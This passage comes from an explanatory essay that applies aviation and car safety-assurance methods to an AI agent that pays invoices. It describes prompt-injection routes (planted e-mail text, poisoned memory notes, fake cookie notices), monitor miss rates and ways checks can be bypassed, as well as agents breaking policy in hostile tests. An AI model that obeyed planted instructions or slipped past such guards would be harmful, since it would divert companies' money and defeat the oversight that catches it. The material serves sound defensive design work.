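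ARINC 653 conformance tests mainly check the interface. They can show that every call behaves as specified, but isolation also depends on the processor, the devices and how the integrator has configured the system. Krodel (2004), in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, a study for the FAA, warns about the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data and that partitions typically share. One partition can fill the cache with its own data and slow down the next, or perhaps even make it fail, while using every ARINC 653 call correctly. Krodel also notes that a design may need health monitors that the standard does not list.

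The problem got worse when manufacturers moved to multicore chips. Fixed slots ensure that only one partition runs at a time on a single processing core, but partitions on different cores run simultaneously and compete for the cache, the memory and the interconnect that links them. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for verifying such software, says that ARINC 653 scheduling is enough to isolate partitions on one core but not on several. A program can take much longer to finish when the other cores are busy, even if it exchanges no data with the programs on them.

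The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) calls the routes for such effects "interference channels". For software at level A or B, manufacturers must identify the channels that could affect it and verify a remedy for each. They must also verify that total demand never exceeds what the chip can supply. According to Green Hills Software, a supplier of avionics operating systems, the FAA document is substantially identical to European guidance from 2022.

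Robust partitioning requires, among other things, that no partition uses more than its allotted time, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. Manufacturers that demonstrate it may verify each application separately, which saves a lot of testing. Otherwise, if an application is still exposed to interference, they have to test it on the actual chip with all the other software running. The FAA considers simulation less likely to find the errors, because the interference happens inside proprietary mechanisms. It offers no guidance on simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run several programs at once, because neither the industry nor the regulators know enough about it yet.

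Agent systems can have interference channels too. The payment model and the monitor might run on separate servers but share an account with an AI provider that limits calls per minute. On a busy day, the payment model could use up the limit and cause the monitor's checks to time out, even though neither component's code refers to the other. If the scaffold treats a timeout as approval, payments then go out unchecked.

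### Freedom from interference in cars

ISO 26262 defines a cascading failure as one in which an element's failure causes another element to fail. TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) explains that the standard groups interference under three headings: timing and execution, memory, and exchange of information. AUTOSAR describes mechanisms to address all three.

**Timing and execution.** Typical faults are a component that never finishes, two components that each wait for the other, and a component that takes too much processor time. Developers place checkpoints in their code, and a program called the watchdog manager checks that the software reaches them often enough, within the right time and in the right order. Developers may need to combine these checks because, for example, the one that measures the time between two checkpoints misses the case where the software never reaches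 the second.

**Memory.** A memory protection unit, similar to an MMU, blocks forbidden writes and alerts the operating system. It protects partitions from each other, but components in the same partition can still corrupt each other's data. AUTOSAR therefore advises against putting components with different ASILs in one partition.

**Exchange of information.** Messages can arrive late, twice, out of order, corrupted, at the wrong receiver or not at all. With end-to-end protection, the sender adds a counter and a checksum (a short number calculated from the message's contents), and the receiver checks both. In one version, the calculation also includes an identifier that only the sender and the intended receiver have, so a misdirected message should fail the check. But the identifier has 16 bits and the checksum only 8, so different identifiers can produce the same checksum. Engineers can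 avoid this by using only identifiers that produce different checksums, which limits them to 255.

Chip makers can also build some of the separation into the hardware. Texas Instruments sells automotive processors with a "safety island" that has its own voltage, clock and reset. The island can keep running critical functions when the rest of the chip crashes.

### Looking for dependent failures

These mechanisms only help with connections that somebody has noticed. ISO (2018) therefore sets requirements for analysing dependent failures, which include cascading and common-cause failures. Freedom from interference only concerns cascading failures, but decomposition also requires protection from common causes, such as a power supply that two brake controllers share.

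Engineers list everything that connects two elements that need to be separate, such as hardware, inputs, code, messages and development tools. For each connection, they ask whether a fault could plausibly pass from one element to the other or affect both. Where one could, they change the design or add a safeguard, then verify that it works. Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference* describes checking whether each sub-part of a QM channel could cause a failure in a connected ASIL channel, and notes that this takes a lot of resources.

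Here is how the analysis might begin for the ledger formatter and the guard:

| What they share | How a fault could spread | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The formatter overwrites the payment limit | Run the guard as a separate process |
| Processor time | The formatter hangs and the guard never runs | The proxy refuses payments without an approval |
| Payment messages | A bug attaches an old approval to a new payment | The guard signs each approval together with the payment's number, account and amount |
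| Vendor records | The formatter changes a bank account | Give the formatter read-only access |
| Disk | The formatter's log fills the disk and the guard can't start | Give the guard its own disk |

Most of these safeguards are routine for a competent software team. Completing the left-hand column is harder, because no procedure guarantees that the team has thought of every entry.

### The isolation mechanism needs the highest level

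An operating system that separates a level D program from a level A program is a level A component, because the separation is only as reliable as the operating system. The FAA notes that partitioning software should have at least the highest level of any software it partitions. For cars, *AUTOSAR Functional Safety* (2014) explains that the operating system "inherits" the ASIL of a safety-related application if it can influence when that application runs.

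Isolation between partitions depends on all the code beneath them, which is a strong reason to keep the kernel small. A full operating system puts a great deal of code there. If each partition instead contains its own operating system services and runs on a minimal kernel, isolation depends only on that kernel and the hardware. Rushby worries about the hardware too, because a single flipped bit in a memory management unit with millions of transistors could cause one partition to keep writing into another's memory.

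An agent usually runs on ordinary servers, where isolation depends on a general-purpose operating system such as Linux. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code and was not developed to level A. So if the guard shares a Linux server with the scaffold, it does not have level A isolation, however carefully the company verified the guard's code.

The company could go back to a federated architecture. Aircraft makers moved to shared computers to save weight, cooling and power, but these hardly matter in an office, and a small separate machine for the guard and the vault costs almost nothing compared with a $12 million theft. The guard would still need an operating system, but would no longer share one with software that handles strangers' e-mail.

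### Wrong messages over permitted channels

Partitioning blocks only unintended effects. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) points out that a faulty component can still affect a healthy one by sending it faulty data or by doing its own job incorrectly. End-to-end protection doesn't prevent this either, because it deals with faults in the communication link. For example, if the model drafts a payment to a thief's account, the draft still reaches the guard complete, on time and with a valid checksum.

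The receiving component therefore has to cope with bad data. In Rushby's example, a thrust reverser that uses data from the engine controller is designed to check that the data is intact and recent, and to do something safe if it isn't. The sender can help by attaching an expiry time. For example, if an oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range per second, and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%, a reading expires after half a second.

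More generally, Rushby proposes certifying each component under explicit assumptions about its neighbours, including how they behave after they fail. In the most demanding case, engineers assume nothing about the neighbours, and the component must remain safe even if a neighbour's behaviour appears malicious. Engineers should design for this case when they build a guard for a language model that reads e-mail from fraudsters.

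Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* summarises aviation regulators' distinction between strict and safe protection. A component is strictly protected from another if nothing the other does affects its operation, and safely protected if nothing the other does affects its safety properties. The guard cannot be strictly protected from the model, because its job is to respond to the model's drafts. But it can be safely protected if no draft can make it approve a payment to an account that isn't in the vendor records.

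Even then, harm can take a route that nobody thinks of as a channel. Concorde's tyres affected the rest of the aircraft through mechanical loads and heat, until one disintegrated and penetrated a fuel tank. In the agent's case, the route could be a clerk. The agent cannot change the vendor records, but the clerk can, and may well do so if the agent sends a note saying that a supplier has changed banks. The guard will then approve the thief's account because it matches the record.

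The guard can at least ignore everything in the e-mail and compare two account numbers, but the monitor has to read the e-mail, which may contain instructions written for the monitor.

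## The case for assuring conventional code around the model

The guard doesn't need to read the e-mail, so a company could rely on it for the safety of every payment without relying on the model. This is the first of the four views on grading agents. Under this view, the model gets the lowest level that a working component can have, and the company assumes that it may request any payment, including the one a thief wants. A small amount of conventional code that limits what a request can do gets the high level.

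### Hard to produce, easy to check

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can only test a learned component from the outside, for example with random inputs and deliberate attacks, and that these tests give very low confidence. The system therefore needs another component to compensate, such as a guard whose checks engineers can assure strongly.

Assuring the conventional code around a model works best when the model's output is hard to produce but easy to check. For example, matching a badly scanned invoice to its purchase order is hard, so a company might use a language model to do it. Once the model has proposed an order, a few lines of code can check that the order exists, is unpaid and matches the invoice amount.

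A guard doesn't need a detailed model of the thing it protects against. The protection system of a nuclear reactor measures a few flows, temperatures and pressures, without a detailed model of the core. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "viability domain" for a region of operation in which a system stays safe. For the accounts-payable agent, this region might be defined by known bank accounts, open orders and a monthly total.

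In 2024, they found no mention of such designs in the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on weak evidence such as red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, and on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. The one exception was the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which combines a formal specification, a model of the world and a verifier. They thought it covered only three of the eight steps of safety engineering and left out hazard analysis, one of the steps most prone to failure.

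### Simplex and run-time assurance

Control engineers used this idea long before language models existed. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, an architecture that pairs a complex controller, which performs better but is hard to verify, with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. A decision module leaves the complex controller in charge only while the simple one could still recover from the complex one's next action. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose main flight control software has a simpler backup based on the older 747. Engineers now call this family of designs run-time assurance.

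Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second. The complex controller can accelerate by up to 3 m/s², the brakes can slow the vehicle by 5 m/s², and the decision module checks the situation ten times a second. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates until the next check, when the vehicle has covered 2.0 metres and reached 20.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.3² / (2 × 5) = 41.2 metres. The module must therefore switch to the brakes once the wall is less than 43.2 metres away.

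That calculation uses the speed and the limits of the engine and brakes. It doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so the answer would still be 43.2 metres if engineers replaced the controller with a language model. The brakes and the decision module need a high assurance level, but the complex controller doesn't, at least for this hazard.

The accounts-payable agent has an even easier fallback because it can simply do nothing. If the guard refuses a payment, the invoice waits for a clerk and the money stays in the company's account. Some agents cannot always stop safely. An agent moving a database might delete the old copy before finishing the new one, and stopping it then could be worse than letting it continue. Its guard has to refuse the deletion, while stopping is still safe.

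### Sandboxes and credentials

The crudest way to restrict an agent is a sandbox, usually a container or virtual machine in which the scaffold runs tools and any code the model writes. An administrator lists the files that programs in the sandbox may read, the directories they may change and the network addresses they may reach. The operating system blocks all other access, even when planted instructions have led the model to attempt it.

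But a sandbox only controls which files and connections an agent can use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows outgoing mail, planted instructions can still leak private data in a plausible e-mail. Similarly, the accounts-payable agent has to connect to the bank, and a sandbox that allows this connection can't prevent it from being used for theft.

Credentials can be more specific. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. The company could ask its bank for a key that can pay existing payees, cannot add new ones and expires after ten minutes. The bank's computers would enforce these limits even if every program at the company failed. However, the bank doesn't have the company's purchase orders, so it would let a double payment through.

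### Rules on tool calls

A guard on tool calls can apply rules based on what the company knows. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a money transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user. AgentSpec evaluates the rules after the model has chosen an action and before the scaffold carries it out. It can then stop the task, run a different action or wait for a person.

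AgentSpec also lets a rule send the decision back to a language model for "self-examination". Such a rule is no longer a guard, because it relies on the kind of component it was supposed to check.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on a robot agent given hazardous household tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in ten hazard categories. The agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without the rules and none with them. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%.

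However, they had written these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, which is a big advantage. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from examples instead, its rules caught only 71% of the robot hazards in new cases. Rules can be enforced reliably, but they may not cover every hazard.

Many policies concern the order of actions. A shop's agent should confirm who a customer is before opening an order, for example. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C for rules like this. It works as follows:

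1. Agent-C keeps a log of every tool call with its inputs and outputs.
2. When the model writes a new call, Agent-C looks up any facts the rules mention, such as which card paid for an order.
3. It translates the log, the new call and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, checks whether the call would break a rule.
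4. If it would, the model has to generate a different call. After a set number of attempts, Agent-C gives up and returns an error.

One of the rules, that a refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card, is close to the company's account check. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which another model played the customer. They added 17 hostile tasks in each setting, where the customer wanted something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the forbidden thing in 5 of the 17 hostile retail tasks when the policy was only in its instructions, and in none with Agent-C.

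That perfect score was to be expected, since the test measured whether the agent broke the rules and Agent-C prevents calls that break them, as Kamath and colleagues prove. The more informative result is that the agent stayed useful. Sonnet's success rate on ordinary retail tasks rose from 76.5% to 80.5%, partly because a run that broke the policy didn't count as a success. The main drawback was speed. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, the average task took 44% longer than with no restrictions.

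The same experiment included DynaGuard, a model-based check. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the forbidden outcome occurred in 20% of hostile retail runs with DynaGuard and 14% with no check. That difference is only about three runs in 51, so DynaGuard probably didn't make things worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

For a level A guard, everything that Agent-C's theorem depends on would also need level A evidence, including the solver, Z3, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The company only needs to compare account numbers and amounts, which doesn't require a solver.

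### Separating the plan from the data

A rule about tool calls can miss a harmful value in a normal-looking call. A payment of $48,200 to a supplier is routine, and whether it is theft may depend on where the account number came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps track of this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It never sees e-mails or other untrusted data.
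2. An interpreter, which is conventional code, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, such as the total on an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits the label.
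5. Before each tool call, a policy in ordinary Python inspects the labels and allows or refuses the call.

White text on a white invoice therefore reaches only the quarantined model. It could make that model return the wrong account number, but it couldn't add a step to the plan, and the number would still be labelled as coming from an e-mail.

According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks planted in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks, with task performance comparable to that of an undefended agent. A 2026 rerun suggests that CaMeL can reduce task performance much more than this. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks. The agent completed 49 tasks and failed at 22, and CaMeL's policies blocked the other 26, including 8 of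 the 16 banking tasks. A better model would probably have failed at fewer tasks, but the policies would still have blocked many legitimate requests.

A rule in the same paper shows why this happens. It permits a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from an untrusted source. In accounts payable, it would block every payment, because the amount always comes from the supplier's invoice. To pay suppliers, the company would have to take the account number from its own records and accept an invoice amount if it matches an order.

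Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, examines the whole plan before any of it runs. It translates the plan into a diagram of possible states and searches every path for a violation. It can therefore check rules about what must eventually happen, for example that every held invoice reaches a clerk. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a cybersecurity agent, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. This gap was expected because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

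The interpreter would need a high assurance level in any of these designs, and the language it runs makes that level harder to reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that even restricted Python still has features such as dynamic typing that make it difficult to analyze a plan automatically.

### Levels for the accounts-payable agent

No standard sets levels for the parts of an AI agent, so this allocation only illustrates how the company could assign them. It uses aviation's letters with the money thresholds from the three example failures: A for a component whose worst failure would be catastrophic, B for critical, C for marginal and D for negligible.

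Suppose first that everything runs in one program on one server, where any part can read the bank credential.

| Component | How it could divert payments | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Requests a payment to a thief's account | A |
| Scaffold | Changes the account number after the check | A |
| Ledger formatter | Overwrites the account number in shared memory | A |
| Agent's memory | Returns a planted note about a supplier's "new" bank | A |
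| Guard | Lets the wrong account through | A |
| Monitor | Approves a payment it should hold | A |
| Credential store | Gives the bank key to the wrong program | A |

Every part now owes level A evidence. The company can't produce this for the model, so it can't justify the system.

Now suppose the company redesigns the payment tool. The new tool has no field for an account number. The model supplies a vendor, an order number and an amount, and the tool looks up the account itself, so the model cannot even request a payment to an unlisted account. The tool, the guard and the credential store move to a small separate machine. The guard approves a payment only if:

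- the order is open and belongs to that vendor
- the warehouse has recorded the delivery
- the amount equals the amount on the order and is below $250,000

Accountants have long used this comparison of order, delivery and invoice, which they call a three-way match. The tool closes each order after paying it, so a supplier who sends the same $180,000 invoice twice is paid only once.

Some invoices, such as those for electricity or legal advice, have no purchase order. The guard allows payment of these only to listed vendors, up to $2,000 each and $50,000 a month in total. It holds everything else for a clerk.

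| Component | Worst failure that remains | Level | Evidence owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool, guard and credential store | Pay a thief's account | A | All 71 objectives, including MC/DC tests |
| Operating system beneath them | Lets another program alter the guard | A | The same, so it has to be very small |
| Vendor, order and delivery records | Contain a thief's account or a false order | A | The same for the software, and two people to approve each change of account |
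| Model | Pays up to $50,000 a month on bad invoices | D | A written description of the task, and tests on past and forged invoices |
| Monitor | Misses those same invoices | D | Tests on forged invoices |
| Scaffold and agent's memory | Lose or delay invoices | D | Written requirements and tests |
| Ledger formatter | Writes a wrong ledger code | D | Written requirements and tests |

The model's level falls because its worst remaining failure would now cost less than $100,000, as long as somebody reconciles the accounts each month. Level D is also about the highest level that a language model could plausibly meet today, because it doesn't require anyone to review the component's internal code.

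The model would stay at level C under aviation's procedure, so a company that adopts this table has to accept the car industry's more lenient rule for splitting a level.

The guard approves whatever matches the records, so the records need level A, although nobody had thought of them as part of the agent. A company that lets any clerk edit the bank accounts in those records would do better to spend money on restricting that access than on an excellent guard.

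### The falling cost of proof

This view depends on companies being able to afford some Level A code, which is expensive. A formal proof, one of the strongest kinds of evidence, shows mathematically that a program has some property for every input in a stated range, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried. Formal proofs used to be very expensive. Engineers needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

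Formal verification now takes much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem, describes how Claude wrote formal proofs that the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries has certain security properties. The work also exposed bugs that nobody had noticed for years.

Level A evidence can include proofs written by a language model, because proofs are hard to produce but easy to check. A conventional program checks each step and rejects a faulty proof, whether a person or a model wrote it. The assurance therefore relies on the checker and not on the model, so the model can have a low level provided that the checker has a high one.

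The proofs cover less than "123 secure libraries" suggests. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they apply to 239 small test programs that call the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs finish normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

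A guard that approves every payment also never crashes. The company would need a second proof, about what its guard approves. For payments with an order, the property might be:

approved(p) ⇒ open(order) ∧ vendor(p) = vendor(order) ∧ delivered(order) ∧ amount(p) = amount(order) ∧ amount(p) < $250,000

This line means that if the guard approves a payment p, all the conditions on the right hold. An accountant could read it and say whether it is what the company wants, which nobody can do with the weights of a language model.

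Someone still has to write the right line. The line above, for instance, omits goods that the company has returned, so a guard could satisfy it and still pay for them. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the assumptions behind it. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of analysis, so they have a commercial interest in the claim. But aviation's record also supports it, since its accidents came from requirements that didn't cover the hazards.

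### Tasks with nothing for code to check

The accounts-payable agent suits this approach unusually well because code can check a payment's account and amount against records the company already keeps. Many other tasks have no property that code can check. For example, no short program can determine whether a contract summary omits an important clause, or whether the work on a lawyer's invoice was worth the price.

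Agents that use a computer through its screen are a difficult case even when the task is simple. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planner can't see the screen, so it must plan in advance for everything that might appear there, such as a cookie notice. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

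Attackers could not add actions to these plans, but they could influence which branch the agent took. In one attack, the agent clicked a fake cookie notice in an advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies on data because a click has no meaning apart from what is on the screen. If the accounts-payable agent paid through the bank's website, the guard would receive the coordinates of a click but no account number.

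Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that even a good guard at a single point isn't enough. A guard can compare an agent's plan with the policy before the agent acts. But someone has to observe the situation to know whether the agent should be acting in it at all, and some problems appear only during the action. They place AgentSpec and Agent-C among the guards that check plans before the agent acts. They also consider turning informal intentions and policies into machine-checkable rules an open problem.

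One proposal uses three layers of checks, each with its own probability of working. If each layer works 99% of the time, all three work at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are correlated. That guarantee is useful for a care robot's daily rounds, but a failure rate of up to 3% is far higher than aviation accepts for systems that lives depend on.

Defenders of the guard reasonably answer that, for many of these tasks, it can limit the damage instead of judging the work. The $50,000 monthly cap limits spending whether or not a lawyer's bill is fair. Another answer is to change the task so that the guard has something to check. A bank tool with named fields gives the guard an amount to compare, while a web page doesn't. Kamath and colleagues could enforce the refund rule only because the shop had recorded how each customer paid.

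Any remaining invoices can go to a person, which is likely to add work for staff. If the company's guard held invoices as often as CaMeL blocked tasks in the 2026 rerun, clerks would receive about 540 of the 2,000 each month. A company with good order records should have far fewer held. One that orders most things by telephone might have more, and could reasonably question whether the agent was worth buying.

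Assuring the conventional code around the model doesn't help when the text itself causes the harm. When a patient is hurt by following bad medical advice, there is no payment or other tool call for a guard to block. Checking the advice requires understanding it, so the check needs a person or another model.

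## The case for combining several model-based checks

Many of the mistakes an agent can make are about meaning. Suppose a manager writes to the accounts-payable agent, "Please settle up with Harlow Printing." Harlow has two unpaid invoices that match open orders, but an earlier e-mail disputes one of them. The guard would approve both payments. Deciding whether the manager meant to include the disputed invoice requires understanding the messages as a sensible reader would, which no short program can do.

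People who approve a long stream of requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using a programming agent that asks permission before it runs commands. Partway through each session, one of the requests showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. In a blog post about these results, also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the monitor is better than constant approval requests. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

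The second view on grading agents is that several monitors like this could together reach a level that none could reach alone. Two monitors that each miss 11% of dangerous actions would together miss only about 1.2% if their failures were independent. Testing would also need far fewer examples. If two independent monitors each caught all 300 forged invoices in a test, together they would miss no more than about 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating the same rate for a single monitor would take about 30,000 forgeries. The car standard offers a precedent, since it lets two ASIL B components share an ASIL D requirement.

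Engineers combine checks in two ways. Layered checks each cover a different hazard, like a lock and a smoke alarm in a house, and all of them have to work. Redundant checks look for the same hazard, like two smoke alarms in the same hallway. One catch is enough, so only redundant checks can be more reliable together than they are individually.

### Three layers for three hazards

Bensalem and colleagues propose layering checks according to when the information they need becomes available. In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check whether the residents are drinking enough, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. A language model writes the plan, which then goes through three layers of checks. The last column below applies the same idea to the accounts-payable agent.

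| Layer | Information it has | Care robot | Accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the policies and the user's role | Rejects a plan that omits the water or takes a running camera through a bathroom | Compares the draft payment with the manager's request |
| Operational | Also the current surroundings | Blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way | Stops payments if the vendor records are out of date |
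| Functional | Also the robot's movements as they happen | Stops when a resident steps into its path, and limits the force of its arm | Stops payments if the day's total rises too fast |

Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, which states the probability that its guarantee holds if its assumption does. The user layer assumes that an authorised person made the request, and guarantees that the plan follows the rules. The operational layer assumes that the plan follows the rules, and guarantees that the robot acts only in conditions it is certified for. The functional layer assumes those conditions, and guarantees that the robot doesn't hit anyone. Because each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption, separate teams can certify the layers using different methods. This resembles Rushby's proposal to certify components under explicit assumptions about their neighbours, but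 adds probabilities to the contracts.

The layers also pass limits down. If two layers set different speed limits, the robot obeys the lower one, and it stays out of any area that even one layer forbids. When a layer cannot continue safely, for example because someone has moved the furniture, it reports back so the model can write a new plan.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three checks are needed, because an early check lacks information and a late one may not stop an unauthorised plan in time. A single program could make all three checks at different times, but it would still have three stages, and outsiders would find it harder to measure each stage separately.

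This argument is convincing for a robot, but less so for software. A payment happens almost instantly, so the guard can check the order, the state of the records and the day's total just before approving it. For the accounts-payable agent, the number of layers looks more like a design choice.

### From a simple sum to the chain rule

Let u, o and f be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The simplest bound needs only these three numbers:

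P(all three hold) ≥ u + o + f − 2

If three layers each work in 99% of runs, all three work in at least 97% of runs. The 97% is the worst case, where the failures never coincide and at least one layer fails in 3% of runs. If the failures were independent, the figure would be 0.99³, or 97.03%, and if the layers always failed together, it would be 99%. Correlation between failures, the main worry with redundant checks, therefore does not weaken this guarantee.

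However, the guarantee for the whole is weaker than for any one layer. To keep the total failure rate below one in a billion using this bound, each of three equally good layers would have to fail less than once in three billion. Layering covers more hazards but doesn't let a designer use weaker parts.

The chain rule gives an exact answer if more information is available:

P(all three hold) = u × P(operational holds, given user holds) × P(functional holds, given both hold)

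The later terms can be higher than o and f because the user layer may remove plans that would have caused problems in later layers. Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The simple sum guarantees at least 0.77, and multiplying the three values as if they were independent gives 0.787. If filtering raises the later terms to 0.94 and 0.96, the chain rule gives 0.857, which still means that at least one layer fails in about one run in seven.

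One weak layer is enough to keep the overall result low. If the operational layer drops to 0.75, the simple sum falls to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 increases it only to 0.73.

The paper also gives an intermediate formula, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together to the simple sum. The result is an upper bound, not a lower bound as Bensalem and colleagues say, because the formula doesn't subtract the probability that all three layers fail together. In their own example it gives 0.830, while the exact calculation from the same inputs gives 0.826. The exact figure should also match the chain rule's 0.857, but it doesn't, because the chain-rule numbers imply that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3% of runs, while the exact calculation assumes 2%. The architecture doesn't depend on these illustrative numbers, but a company should use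 the simple sum until it has good data for anything more precise.

### Why the probabilities are hard to measure

Even the simple sum needs a trustworthy number for each layer. Standard statistical bounds assume independent samples, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that each of an agent's steps depends on what came before. If a planted note in the accounts-payable agent's memory affected 200 payments in a row, those payments would be closer to one observation than to 200. The company could start every invoice with a fresh context and no memory, which would make its tests more informative, but the agent would lose the benefits of memory. Statisticians have methods for dependent data, but nobody has yet adapted them to layers like these.

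The uncertainty also grows with each layer. Suppose the company measures each of three layers at 99%, give or take half a percentage point. The simple sum is then 97%, give or take one and a half points. If each measurement has 95% confidence, the confidence that all three ranges are correct could be as low as 85%.

A model update voids the probability estimates, so the company has to measure them again with the new model, though the contracts can stay the same. Bensalem and colleagues therefore treat their formulas as a target for certification and don't claim that anyone can certify a system with them yet.

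### Several monitors for one hazard

With redundant checks, much depends on how many monitors must object before the system holds a payment. Suppose three monitors each miss 5% of fraudulent invoices and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones, and their mistakes are independent. For about 2,000 honest invoices a month, the results would be:

| Rule for holding a payment | Fraud missed | Honest invoices held |
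|---|---|---|
| Single monitor flags it | 5% | 100 |
| Any of the three flags it | about 0.01% | 285 |
| At least two flag it | 0.7% | 15 |
| All three flag it | 14% | fewer than 1 |

The company would probably let any one monitor hold a large payment, since a wrongly held invoice takes up only a few minutes of a clerk's time. For small payments, it might prefer to hold a payment only when two of the three monitors flag it.

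A programming agent makes hundreds of tool calls, so false alarms matter more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor with two stages. A model first gives a quick yes or no on each action. If it flags the action, it reasons at length and decides again, and the system blocks the action only if both stages flag it. The quick stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because the set of dangerous actions had only 52 examples. The second stage made the agent more convenient but less safe, which was a reasonable trade for that product but would be a bad one where a missed action could divert a payment.

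Anthropic also screens what the agent reads for planted instructions, so a prompt injection has to get past that screen, the agent's own training and the monitor. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models when these checks were on. That is a very good result but weak evidence about the checks, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without them. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and the testers had developed the attacks against an older model.

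### What decomposition would require

The car standard allows two weaker components to be used only if they are sufficiently independent and each of the two new requirements achieves the safety goal by itself, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019). If the components are not independent enough, both keep the original level.

BMW's engineers found that requiring each half to be sufficient by itself is a serious obstacle for learned components. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks elsewhere. In a simplified version, separate neural networks track objects by radar, camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car brakes if at least two of them detect an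 obstacle too close ahead.

An example with invented numbers shows the benefit. Three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively in 1,000 encounters. Allowing for the limited data, their estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing the combined system directly would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

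BMW's engineers still could not lower the level of any sensor channel. Under ISO 26262, decomposition reduces the evidence each channel needs, but each must still meet the original requirement alone, and a network that sometimes misses a pedestrian doesn't. Werling and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the standard, and they have a point, since the voting clearly makes the car safer. Their statistical framework supported the system's regulatory approval, so imperfect components can get credit if engineers measure them and their common weaknesses in detail. Even then, the channels kept their original level.

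A designer who wanted to replace one high-level monitor with two lower-level ones would therefore have to show that:

1. Each monitor, working alone, catches diverted payments as reliably as the original requirement demands. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that calibrating the score at which a monitor raises an alarm can give a statistical guarantee, but the monitor is still only as good as the score.
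2. Nothing they share is likely to make both fail. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist for car software, includes shared libraries, shared inputs, the same development methods and the same staff. For monitors, the list would also include the base model, the training data and the prompt.
3. The code that combines their verdicts meets the original level. This is the easy part, because it needs only a few lines.

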